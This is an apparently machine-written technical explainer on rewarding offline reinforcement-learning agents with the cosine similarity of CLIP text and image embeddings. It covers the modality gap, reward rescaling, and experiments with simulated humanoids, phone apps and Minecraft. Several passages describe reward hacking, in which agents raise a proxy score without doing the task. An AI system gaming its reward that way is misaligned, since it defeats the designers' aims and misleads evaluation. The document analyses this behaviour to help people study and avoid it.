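# Rewards for offline reinforcement learning from the similarity of text and image embeddings

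## Offline learning, shared embeddings and the similarity reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a simulated figure learns behaviour that earns a high numerical reward. Someone normally has to program that reward. This is easy when the task is to move a simulated walker forward, because the simulator supplies the walker's speed, but hard when success can only be judged from camera images. In that case, a neural network that relates pictures to sentences can provide the reward. The designer describes the task in a sentence, and the network converts the sentence and each camera image into lists of numbers called embeddings. The closer an image's embedding is to the sentence's, the higher the reward.

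Laboratories hold large stores of robot video and logged actions with no rewards attached. A similarity reward can score these recordings against any sentence that describes a task, and an agent can then learn from them without new trials.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

At every time step the agent observes a state s, such as joint angles and speeds or a camera image, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

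An online agent alternates between acting and learning, so its latest policy keeps producing new data. In the offline problem, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm gets a static dataset of transitions (s, a, s′, r), and the policy acts only after training has ended. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action in each state. Its errors compound because a mistake takes the policy into a state that the data do not cover, where further mistakes are more likely. Even if every recorded action was optimal, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the episode's length, whereas it grows linearly for a learner that can visit the states its own policy reaches and obtain the right action there.

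To do better than the recorded behaviour, an algorithm must evaluate actions that nobody took. Most algorithms do this with a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s. Q-learning, the classic method, adjusts Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The dataset supplies r and s′, but the maximum is over every possible a′, including actions absent from the data, for which Q is little more than a guess.

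Guesses of this kind are too high on average, even if the errors are as often negative as positive. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, trace the bias to taking the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5. That error enters the value of the preceding state, and so on back through the episode. An online agent eventually tries the overrated action, gets a lower reward than it predicted and lowers the estimate. An offline agent cannot try the action, so its policy drifts towards actions that the data don't cover.

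Fujimoto and colleagues designed TD3, an online algorithm, to reduce this bias. It trains two critics, networks that estimate Q, alongside an actor, the network that holds the policy. TD3 uses the lower of the two critics' estimates in the target, so an overestimate spreads only if both critics overestimate. It also updates the actor once for every two critic updates and adds a little random noise to the next action in the target, which smooths out narrow, spurious peaks in Q. TD3 does not constrain the policy to stay close to recorded actions.

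Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that TD3 alone does poorly on most offline data, so they added a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. In the resulting method, TD3+BC, the actor maximises λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where a is the recorded action. The squared penalty has a fixed range, while Q grows with the size of the rewards, so they set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q. Replacing 2.5 with 1 gave imitation more weight, replacing it with 4 gave Q more weight, and on some tasks either change reduced performance.

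Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoided unrecorded actions altogether while fitting values. Their algorithm, IQL, fits a function V(s) to the Q values of the actions recorded in each state, using a lopsided squared error: the error has weight τ where Q lies above V, and 1 − τ where it lies below. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, V comes out at τ itself, so 0.5 (the plain average) for τ = 0.5 and 0.9 for τ = 0.9. A high τ thus approaches the value of the best recorded action without any maximum over untried ones. Q then learns from r + γV(s′). The policy comes from weighted copying, in which each recorded action counts with weight

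exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))).

The difference Q − V is the action's advantage, and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0, all actions get the same weight and IQL reduces to behavioural cloning.

Because values travel backwards through the dataset, IQL can join the good part of one recording to the good part of another. On six maze datasets with few or no complete good routes, it scored 378 in total, out of about 600 for six perfect policies. TD3+BC scored 164 and behavioural cloning 100. On ordinary walking and hopping data, IQL and TD3+BC scored nearly the same. IQL remains a standard choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which proposes a newer offline method, describes it as background. Both IQL and TD3+BC steer the agent away from what the data do not cover. Li, Misra and colleagues showed in *Survival Instinct in Offline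 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this tendency, called pessimism, can produce good policies even from wrong rewards.

### Texts and images in one space

Similarity rewards come from contrastive vision-language models, the best known of which is CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts, and both produce vectors of the same dimension. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) summarises the training as matching each image in a batch to its caption, and each caption to its image, using only the cosines between their vectors. SigLIP, a later model from Google, instead classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

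The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (u · v) / (|u| |v|). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Models usually scale every embedding to length 1 first, so the similarity is just the dot product.

CLIP's loss depends only on the differences between the cosines in a batch, because it turns them into probabilities by dividing them by a temperature, exponentiating and normalising. Adding 0.3 to every cosine would change nothing. Even small differences have a large effect. At a temperature of 0.01, a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the probability. A model can therefore match captions to images very well while the cosine of a correct pair stays far below 1.

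Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, and named this separation the modality gap. The usual measure of the gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also uses this measure.

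The cause of the gap is still disputed. Liang and colleagues argued that each untrained encoder maps all its inputs into its own narrow cone, and that contrastive training then keeps the two cones apart at a distance that depends on the temperature. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an experiment that removed the difference between the starting cones and the other suspected causes. There was still a gap at the end of training, which suggests that the contrastive loss alone produces it. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) reports the gap in SigLIP and proves a version of it for an idealised end of training, where every matching pair has a positive dot product and every mismatched pair a negative one. A flat boundary then separates all the image embeddings from nearly all the text embeddings. With ten billion pairs in a thousand dimensions, at most about a thousand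 texts could fall on the images' side.

Larger models reduce the gap but do not eliminate it. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that it shrank fairly steadily as either encoder grew, except for a slight rise with the two largest image encoders. Deliberately closing the gap may not improve results, since *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) notes that altering it has helped in some uses and harmed in others.

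The gap between text and image embeddings matters for a reward because the image embeddings share a large common component. Since each embedding has length 1, this leaves only a small component to distinguish one frame from the next. Frames from a single simulator or kitchen also look much alike. For both reasons, the cosines between one sentence and thousands of such frames tend to fall in a narrow range.

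### Labelling a dataset

Reward labelling fills in the missing r in every recorded transition. The procedure is short:

1. Embed the instruction once and scale the vector to length 1.
2. Embed every recorded frame, or every short clip ending at that frame, and scale these vectors too.
3. Take the dot product of the instruction's vector with each frame's vector. This is the cosine.
4. Rescale the cosines, for example so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
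5. Store each result as the reward of the transition that led to the frame.
6. Run an offline algorithm on the completed dataset.

The encoders need no further training, and the frame embeddings do not depend on the instruction, so they can be stored and reused. Labeling the whole dataset for a new task then requires only one text embedding and its dot product with each frame embedding.

In *GenRL*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of labelling to data with neither rewards nor captions. The data came from simulated walking bodies and a simulated kitchen, and included both undirected exploration and the experience of agents practising particular tasks. They used SigLIP for single frames and InternVideo2, a model that relates video to text, for eight-frame clips. They then trained IQL, TD3+BC and TD3 with the cosine similarities as rewards, and used the simulators'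 own rewards only for evaluation. A simulated humanoid had already learned to hold poses from a CLIP similarity reward, but in online training.

The vectors in this example are invented and have three numbers each, while real embeddings have hundreds. The instruction "the robot is standing" has the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8), and a recording contains three frames.

| Frame | Embedding | Cosine | Rescaled reward |
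|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lying down | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.168 | 0 |
| Robot halfway up | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.224 | 0.5 |
| Robot standing | (0.96, 0.168, 0.224) | 0.280 | 1 |

For the standing frame the sum is 0 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.168 + 0.8 × 0.224 = 0.28. All three images have 0.96 in the first position and the text has 0 there, which is a small example of a modality gap. No image with 0.96 in that position could score above 0.28 against this sentence, so the standing frame gets the highest score possible for such an image. The scores put the frames in the right order, but success and failure differ by only 0.112 on a scale that nominally runs from −1 to 1.

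### Shifting and scaling the reward

Whether that narrow band matters depends on the task and the algorithm. Replacing every reward r with kr + c, where k is positive, changes the return of an episode of fixed length T to k times the old return plus c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)). The added amount is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In theory, raw cosines are therefore as good as rescaled ones when episodes have a fixed length.

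This no longer holds if episodes can end early, because a longer episode includes the constant more times. Suppose the episode in the example ends when the robot stands or after ten frames, whichever comes first, and rewards are not discounted. With raw cosines, getting up in three frames earns 0.168 + 0.224 + 0.280 = 0.672, while lying still for ten frames earns 1.68, so the best policy is to stay on the floor. Subtracting 0.28 from every reward reverses the order, because getting up then earns −0.168 and lying still earns −1.12.

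The same subtraction does harm if the episode ends early only when the robot falls. A fall in the first frame, scored like lying down, then gives a total reward of −0.112 and ends the episode, whereas getting up and remaining upright gives −0.168, so falling scores higher. No reward follows the end of an episode, so ending counts as 0, and the subtracted constant determines whether that is better or worse than continuing. A designer therefore has to choose the constant with the ending rule in mind. Kostrikov and colleagues subtract 1 from the rewards in their maze tasks, which turns a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere into 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, so every step of delay lowers the total. Rescaling rewards to the range from 0 to 1 does not remove the problem. In the first version of the example, ten frames spent halfway up would total 5, and standing up promptly would total 1.5.

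Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant never changes which policy is best, but it can change which policy an algorithm finds. IQL weights each recorded action by exp(β × advantage), and advantages grow in proportion to the rewards, so making the rewards ten times larger has the same effect on the policy as making β ten times larger. Kostrikov and colleagues used β = 3 for walking and hopping tasks. At that setting, an action with an advantage of 0.05 gets a weight of exp(0.15), or about 1.16, so IQL favours it only slightly over an average action. An advantage of 1 gives a weight of exp(3), or about 20. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) uses β in the same way, to set how far the policy moves from the recorded behaviour towards the greedy policy. Training IQL on raw cosines with the usual β may therefore produce something close to behavioural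 cloning, whatever the instruction was. The effect is weaker where one good action improves many later frames, because advantages can build up over many steps.

In the example, stretching the cosines to the range from 0 to 1 multiplies every advantage by about 9. An advantage of 0.05 becomes 0.45, and its weight rises from 1.16 to 3.8. The cosines can also be stretched too far. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weights at 100, which an advantage of 1.54 reaches at β = 3. IQL gives a good action and an excellent one the same weight if both reach the cap. Taking the ends of the scale from the data is risky too, because the frame with the highest cosine receives a reward of 1 even if no recording shows the task.

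TD3+BC is sensitive to a constant added to the rewards but not to their scale, the reverse of IQL. Multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies Q by ten and divides λ, the weight on Q, by ten, so the balance with the copying term stays the same. A constant cancels out of IQL's advantage as long as episodes do not end early, but in TD3+BC it changes the average size of Q and therefore λ. With γ = 0.99 and an average cosine of 0.224, Q settles near 22.4 in long episodes. Subtracting the lowest cosine, 0.168, from every reward lowers Q to 5.6. This makes λ four times as large and quadruples the influence of Q relative to the copying term, even though the differences in reward between frames are unchanged.

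Reward scaling affects results even with ordinary benchmark rewards. For IQL, Kostrikov and colleagues divided the rewards in their walking and hopping data by the difference between the best and worst return in each dataset. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) tested variants of IQL and found that leaving out reward normalisation cut the total return by 17.2 per cent, more than a badly chosen learning rate or τ did. Those rewards came from simulators, not embeddings. Scale probably matters more for raw cosines, because their spread is narrower.

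### Proxy and true reward

Rescaling a similarity reward cannot correct it if the cosine ranks the wrong frame highest. The similarity reward is a proxy used in training for the true reward, which measures the success the designer cares about but can often be computed only for evaluation. The two can differ because contrastive training taught the encoders to match captions with pictures, and a picture can match a caption through its objects or background even when the task is not done. A high reward for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction is a false positive, and a low reward for behaviour that does is a false negative. Training magnifies false positives because selecting a policy for its score also selects for errors in its favour, which is also why the maximum of noisy values is too high. Raising the proxy through behaviour that does not achieve the task is called reward hacking.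 Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), who train image generators with a CLIP score among the rewards in *ReCAST*, warn that optimising any single proxy too strongly easily leads to it. Errors in the similarity reward also last longer than errors in Q, because a new trial exposes an overrated action, while the encoder gives the same image the same wrong score every time.

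## Posing a simulated humanoid with one sentence

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, sit in the lotus position and do the splits. They wrote one sentence for each pose, and the only reward was the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of that sentence and the current camera image. They did not fine-tune CLIP.

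An earlier paper, *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022), rewarded agents with the dot product of CLIP's text and image embeddings. One agent learned to balance a double pendulum, but others failed to push two pucks together, stack a block or place one block to the right of another. For a sentence about a yellow object close to a blue one, the reward rose as the objects approached each other but fell in the image where they were closest. Mahmoudieh and colleagues solved the failed tasks by training CLIP on robot images with automatic captions. CLIP was good at locating named objects, so simple rules could turn their positions into captions such as "on the left of".

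Both groups trained online. Rocamonde and colleagues used DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, for a task with a few discrete actions, and SAC, an actor-critic algorithm, for continuous movements. The agent stores its experience in a buffer, CLIP scores the stored frames in batches, and the algorithm learns from the scored steps. This is reward labelling on a growing dataset. An offline agent can learn to kneel only if the recordings contain something close to kneeling, so the success rates below do not apply to offline learning. The reward function can still be used offline, and Mazzaglia and colleagues later used the same cosine similarity that way.

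### Adding a baseline sentence

A frame's cosine also depends on features that have nothing to do with the task, such as how much of the picture the robot fills. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues offer a version of the reward with a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s now stand for the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current frame, each scaled to length 1. The reward is

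1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the straight line through b and g, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far s moves towards that line.

At α = 0 the projection term vanishes and the reward is 1 − ½‖s − g‖². Both vectors have length 1, so ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s·g and the reward equals s·g, their cosine similarity. At α = 1 the reward depends only on the frame's position along the line.

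In an invented example, each embedding has three numbers. The first measures posture (positive for kneeling, negative for upright), the second measures how prominent the robot is, and the third measures a property found only in images. The goal is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the baseline is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), so they differ only in posture. One frame shows the robot kneeling far from the camera, with embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8). Another shows it crouching close to the camera, with embedding (0, 0.8, 0.6).

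| Frame | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, far away | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Crouching, close up | 0.64 | 0.775 | 0.82 |

The plain cosine ranks the crouching frame above the kneeling one because the crouching robot fills more of the picture. Full projection replaces each frame's second and third numbers with 0.8 and 0, the values they have at every point on the line. The kneeling frame then coincides with the goal. The crouching frame becomes (0, 0.8, 0), which is 0.6 away from the goal, so its reward is 1 − ½ × 0.36 = 0.82.

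With full projection, a frame with no robot in it would also score 1 if its first number happened to be 0.6, and the difference between two sentences may leave out part of the task. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore treated α as a setting to tune and found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

In practice the projection may do little more than stretch the scale of the rewards, which ordinary rescaling can do without a second sentence. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, varied α on recordings of a simulated arm picking up a cube. A higher α widened the range of the rewards, but when they rescaled the curves for one episode to a common range, the curves nearly coincided.

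### Realistic images

Rocamonde and colleagues first tested the reward on two standard toy problems with known true rewards. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in MountainCar it drives a car up a hill. CartPole normally ends when the pole falls, so the agent would learn to keep the pole up from any positive reward. To prevent this, they removed the rules that end an episode early.

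In CartPole the CLIP reward peaked with the pole upright at every α. In MountainCar it peaked in roughly the right place, but the curve leading there was so irregular that no agent learned the task. With realistic textures on the car and the mountain, and with the baseline sentence, the reward rose along the track much as the hill does. Agents reached 100 per cent success in CartPole and the textured MountainCar at most values of α. Agents probably failed in the standard MountainCar because its drawing looks too little like the pictures in CLIP's training data.

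Rendering mattered as much for the humanoid. With the simulator's original colours, it knelt successfully in 36 per cent of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a fixed camera angled slightly downwards raised it to 100 per cent. A designer using an existing dataset can make such changes only if it includes the simulator states needed to render the scenes again.

### Eight poses

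For the main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues used the largest CLIP model then publicly available, cosine similarity without a baseline as the reward, and the first sentence they tried for each pose. They trained for ten million steps, in episodes of 100 steps.

| Sentence | Success |
|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
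| "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

The simulator has no true reward for most of these poses, so one author judged them by eye. This rater watched 100 episodes per pose and sorted them by whether the robot held the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. Written criteria covered doubtful cases. For example, a kneeling robot needed both knees on the floor, and hands that merely touched did not count as crossed arms. A single rater who knows the intended pose may be lenient, and Rocamonde and colleagues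 acknowledge possible bias and published videos of the agents. However, their choice of policy was strict, because they judged the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, where reward hacking would be most likely to appear.

They suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator because the humanoid has round feet. For crossed arms and hands on hips, they blame CLIP. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, so a robot with its arms at its sides may already score almost as well as one that follows the sentence. The baseline sentence did not help with any of the three poses. Results at α = 0.2 were about the same as without it, and higher values of α made them worse. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) add in *VLM-RM*, a blog post on the work, that the robot could briefly cross its arms or stand on one leg but could do neither competently.

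### EPIC distance and model size

Training and rating a policy for every version of a reward takes a lot of time and compute. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions on a set of transitions without training a policy. It first removes differences that cannot change which policy is best, then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In that work, the distance between a learned reward and the true reward predicted the return of policies trained on the learned one.

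For the humanoid, a rater labelled each frame 1 if it showed the goal pose and 0 if it did not. The correlation then depends on how well CLIP separates the two groups:

ρ = (spread of the labels ÷ spread of the CLIP rewards) × (mean CLIP reward of goal frames − mean CLIP reward of other frames),

where spread means standard deviation. Suppose half the frames show the goal, so that the labels have a spread of 0.5. If the CLIP rewards have a spread of 0.05 and average 0.28 on goal frames and 0.22 on the others, then ρ = 0.6 and the distance is about 0.45.

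This test suits offline work because it needs only recorded frames and some labels. However, its result stays the same when the reward is rescaled or a constant is added, though either change can affect what an offline algorithm learns. The test also averages over the dataset, so a rare frame with a wrongly high score barely affects the result, even though a policy may learn to seek out that frame.

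Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models on kneeling. The EPIC distance to the human labels fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size, but agents trained with the three smaller models never succeeded, while those trained with the largest always did. A falling EPIC distance therefore reflected progress but could not be used to predict when the reward would become good enough to train on. They also report that some agents trained with smaller models behaved in ways that looked like reward hacking, and that this disappeared with larger models.

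### Whether larger encoders remove the failures

Rocamonde and colleagues conclude from these results that the failures they saw come from limits of current CLIP models, and that larger models will overcome most of these limits. Their direct evidence is one pose that the humanoid could learn with one model. They did not repeat the size comparison on other poses because human rating costs too much. Later work supports the claim for some failures and contradicts it for others.

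A small encoder can fail even though its scores contain useful information. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an agent could not learn CartPole from the rewards of an 86-million-parameter CLIP model as released. They then adjusted a small set of added parameters, about 0.2 per cent of the model's size, so that mirror images received similar rewards and upside-down images received different ones. The agent then learned the task without a larger encoder or the true reward. In their main tests, they first tuned the encoder on the true reward until it partly worked. The same kind of adjustment then reduced the EPIC distance on all four tasks, including from 0.43 to 0.28 on CartPole. It could not help a model that was unable to interpret the scene at all. The study left out the humanoid poses because they have no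 true reward to measure against.

Movement is a harder case for the claim, because a reward computed from one frame cannot describe it. Running requires the legs to alternate, but the cosine is highest in the single pose that best matches "running", so the agent gets the most from this reward by holding that pose. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a CLIP image reward to the task rewards of a simulated humanoid and trained it online. The average return, out of a possible 1,000, rose from 577 to 729 for standing and from 257 to 654 for a simple balancing task, but fell from 648 to 15 for running. It also fell on two sitting tasks, so the added reward did not help with every still pose. The CLIP model was the same size as one that had failed to teach kneeling in 2023, which may explain part of the drop, but even a larger model could not tell from a single frame whether the legs are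 alternating.

Even with a strong encoder, an agent can fail to learn a task with several stages if the reward comes from one sentence that describes only the end. Ateş and colleagues used PE-Core-bigG, a newer encoder from Meta, with realistic rendering, six cameras and the baseline projection at α = 0.9. A sentence about the finished task gave a nearly flat reward while the arm was still approaching the cube, and the agent never succeeded. With the same encoder, but with separate sentences for approaching, aligning and grasping and a learned rule for switching between them, the agent succeeded in about 98 per cent of episodes.

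Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) also prove a theoretical limit in *Is CLIP ideal?*. A space like CLIP's, which measures the match with a single cosine, cannot represent the basic contents of images correctly and also handle any one of three things: which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, and negation. Their proof starts from an image of two objects. Its embedding must lie close to those of both objects and far from all others, which places it at their sum. A sum is the same in either order, so it cannot record which object is on the left. The result is about an ideal space that gets every such case right, so it does not rule out recognising a particular pose. A larger encoder might well learn crossed arms as a separate visual concept, as the largest CLIP model apparently did with kneeling. A larger encoder alone is less likely to solve instructions that depend on arbitrary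 arrangements of objects, like the block tasks of Mahmoudieh and colleagues.

### Comparing with the first frame, and captioning

A baseline can also be an image. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, subtract each frame's similarity to the first frame of the episode:

0.7 × cos(frame, goal sentence) − 0.3 × cos(frame, first frame).

The second term penalises frames that still look like the start. The score was tested on four recorded frames from each of six successful episodes of simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, stacking cubes and inserting a peg. The frames were taken at 0, 33, 66 and 100 per cent completion, giving 18 steps from one frame to the next. The score rose on 13 of these steps, or 72 per cent.

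Image-text similarity was compared with a method that captions each frame first. A generative vision-language model described each frame in text, and a text encoder compared the description with the goal sentence. This avoids the modality gap, because both embeddings come from text, but the best captioning prompts got only 12 of the 18 steps right (67 per cent). Some captions described progress that had not happened, such as a peg being partly inserted when it was lying on the table. When the prompt included the goal, captions tended to repeat it. A third prompt asked only for actions that had visibly been completed and allowed the answer that there were none. For every frame, the model answered that there were none, so the score never rose.

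A difference of one step in 18 is too small to show that direct comparison is more accurate. But direct comparison is much faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per frame instead of 2 seconds. At those speeds, a million recorded frames would take about 83 minutes rather than 23 days.

The first-frame penalty also makes the test easier. The first frame has a cosine of 1 with itself, so any visible change lowers the penalty, whether or not it brings the goal closer. If the cosine with the first frame falls to 0.9, the score rises by 0.03, as much as it would if the cosine with the goal sentence rose by about 0.04. Knocking an object over could raise the score that much. The penalty may therefore explain part of why the score rose from the first frame to the last in all six episodes, though it rose at every step in only two. Small objects were a particular problem. The peg was about 7 pixels wide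 in CLIP's input and fitted inside one of the 32-pixel squares into which the encoder divides an image.

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents online with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, using the similarity score as an extra reward alongside a hand-made one. With both rewards, a simulated four-legged robot learned to reach a target faster and more reliably than with the hand-made reward alone. Because the hand-made reward was always present, the experiment did not test whether the robot could learn the task from the similarity score alone.

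## Scoring against competing descriptions: a virtual house, a phone and Minecraft

Plain cosine similarity may score a humanoid with its arms at its sides almost as high for "arms crossed" as one that has crossed them. One way to separate such cases is to base the reward on whether the image fits the instruction better than it fits other sentences. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents this way in a virtual house and on an emulated phone in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. A similar reward already existed for Minecraft, and another group later used it to label recorded play for offline learning.

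### From cosines to a yes or no

Let c₁ be the cosine between the current frame and the instruction, and c₂ to c_N its cosines with the competing descriptions. The softmax function turns these N numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The instruction's probability is

P = exp(c₁/τ) ÷ (exp(c₁/τ) + exp(c₂/τ) + … + exp(c_N/τ)),

where τ is the temperature. Baumli and colleagues give a reward of 1 if P is above a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. The softmax itself is CLIP's ordinary rule for classifying pictures, which *CLIP-Motion* (2023) states with one caption per category and a learned temperature.

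In this example, the phone screen shows the calculator, τ is 0.01, and the cosines are invented. The third column uses the first four descriptions, and the last column adds a fifth that means nearly the same as the first.

| Description | Cosine | Probability among four | Probability among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Screenshot of Calculator on Android" | 0.28 | 0.944 | 0.486 |
| "Screenshot of Clock on Android" | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
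| "Screenshot of Gmail on Android" | 0.23 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| "Screenshot of Chrome on Android" | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| "Screenshot of an app for doing sums" | 0.28 | – | 0.486 |

The calculator's similarity is only 0.03 higher than the clock's, but this is enough to give it a probability of 0.944, so the frame earns a reward of 1 at β = 0.5. Adding the fifth description splits the probability between two correct answers, so the same frame earns 0, a false negative. The temperature matters as much. At τ = 0.1, the calculator's probability among the original four descriptions is only 0.345, which is below β.

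As in CLIP's training, anything that raises or lowers all the cosines equally cancels out. This includes the part of the modality gap that is common to all the texts. In contrast, Rocamonde and colleagues use a baseline sentence that does not compete with the instruction for probability.

The cancellation also hides cases where no description on the list fits. Suppose the phone shows its home screen, with the calculator icon in the middle, and all four cosines are 0.08 lower than in the table. The calculator description still gets a probability of 0.944, so the agent earns the full reward without opening anything. Adding a fifth description, "Screenshot of the Android home screen", with a cosine of 0.27 would lower the calculator's probability to below 0.001.

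### A house and a phone

Baumli and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used CLIP models without adapting them to either of the two environments, Playhouse and AndroidEnv. Playhouse is a simulated home that the agent sees in first person. The agent had to find a named object and get as close to it as possible, lift an object, or put one object near another. In AndroidEnv, the agent sees the screen of an emulated phone and can swipe, touch and type. In one set of tasks, it had to open one of ten common apps, and a larger set added fifty less familiar ones.

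All training was online and used an algorithm called Muesli. For each family of tasks, one agent received its goals as text and learned from the CLIP reward alone. An episode ended as soon as the reward was 1, or when time ran out. An agent therefore could not collect more reward by delaying, but a single false positive ended the episode with the full reward.

Baumli and colleagues drew the competing descriptions at random from the other goals an agent could achieve in the environment. They kept the list fixed throughout training, because redrawing it would have given the same frame different rewards at different times.

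Raising the threshold β usually improves precision, the share of rewarded cases in which the agent really achieved the goal, but lowers recall, the share of real successes that earn a reward. Baumli and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying β on a fixed set of Playhouse recordings. They do not report the β or τ they used for training. Among models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones gave better combinations of precision and recall, and the more accurate models also produced agents with higher true returns.

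The proxy and true rewards rose together during training. Baumli and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. They also report a systematic gap between the two curves, which they attribute to errors in the CLIP reward. However, their plots compare the proxy on training goals with the true reward on goals held out for evaluation, so part of the gap may come from the agent's difficulty with new goals. They saw no reward hacking, where the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising, but they checked only as far as their training budget allowed.

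The phone agents also did better with templates that described the finished state in detail, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", than with commands such as "Open [TASK]". Baumli and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows.

As with the humanoid, an offline designer can reuse the reward but cannot expect the same returns. The designer can also reuse the precision-recall test, since it needs only recordings. If no recorded frame passes the threshold, every reward is 0, so all advantages are 0 and IQL reduces to behavioural cloning. To reproduce the rule that success ends the episode, the designer must also mark the first rewarded frame of each recording as terminal.

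### MineCLIP

Minecraft is a game in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials, build and fight monsters. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained MineCLIP, a contrastive model for the game, on 640,000 pairs of short YouTube clips and their spoken narration. They started from CLIP's weights and adjusted only the last two layers of each encoder. An added network combines the embeddings of the latest 16 frames into one video embedding, so the score can reflect movement.

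MineCLIP's reward uses the same kind of probability P but no yes-or-no threshold:

r = max(P − 1/N, 0).

Random guessing among N descriptions would give each a probability of 1/N. The formula rewards only the part of P above that level. In the phone example, the calculator frame would get a reward of 0.944 − 0.25 = 0.694 with four descriptions and 0.486 − 0.2 = 0.286 with five. For "shear a sheep", the competing descriptions may include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow".

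Fan and colleagues subtract 1/N from P and set negative results to zero because they consider probabilities below chance too uncertain to use. A view of empty grass that fits four descriptions equally well then gets no reward, whereas P alone would give it 0.25 at every step. Agents trained on P alone milked a cow in 8.6 per cent of episodes and never succeeded in hunting one. With the adjusted reward, agents succeeded in 64.5 per cent of episodes at milking and 83.5 per cent at hunting.

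Fan and colleagues trained their agents online, alternating between PPO and imitation of the agents' own best episodes. In the tasks below, the agents also received a true reward when they succeeded. The last column shows results for agents trained with the original CLIP instead of MineCLIP.

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward | Success reward only | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% | 0% |
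| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% | 0% |

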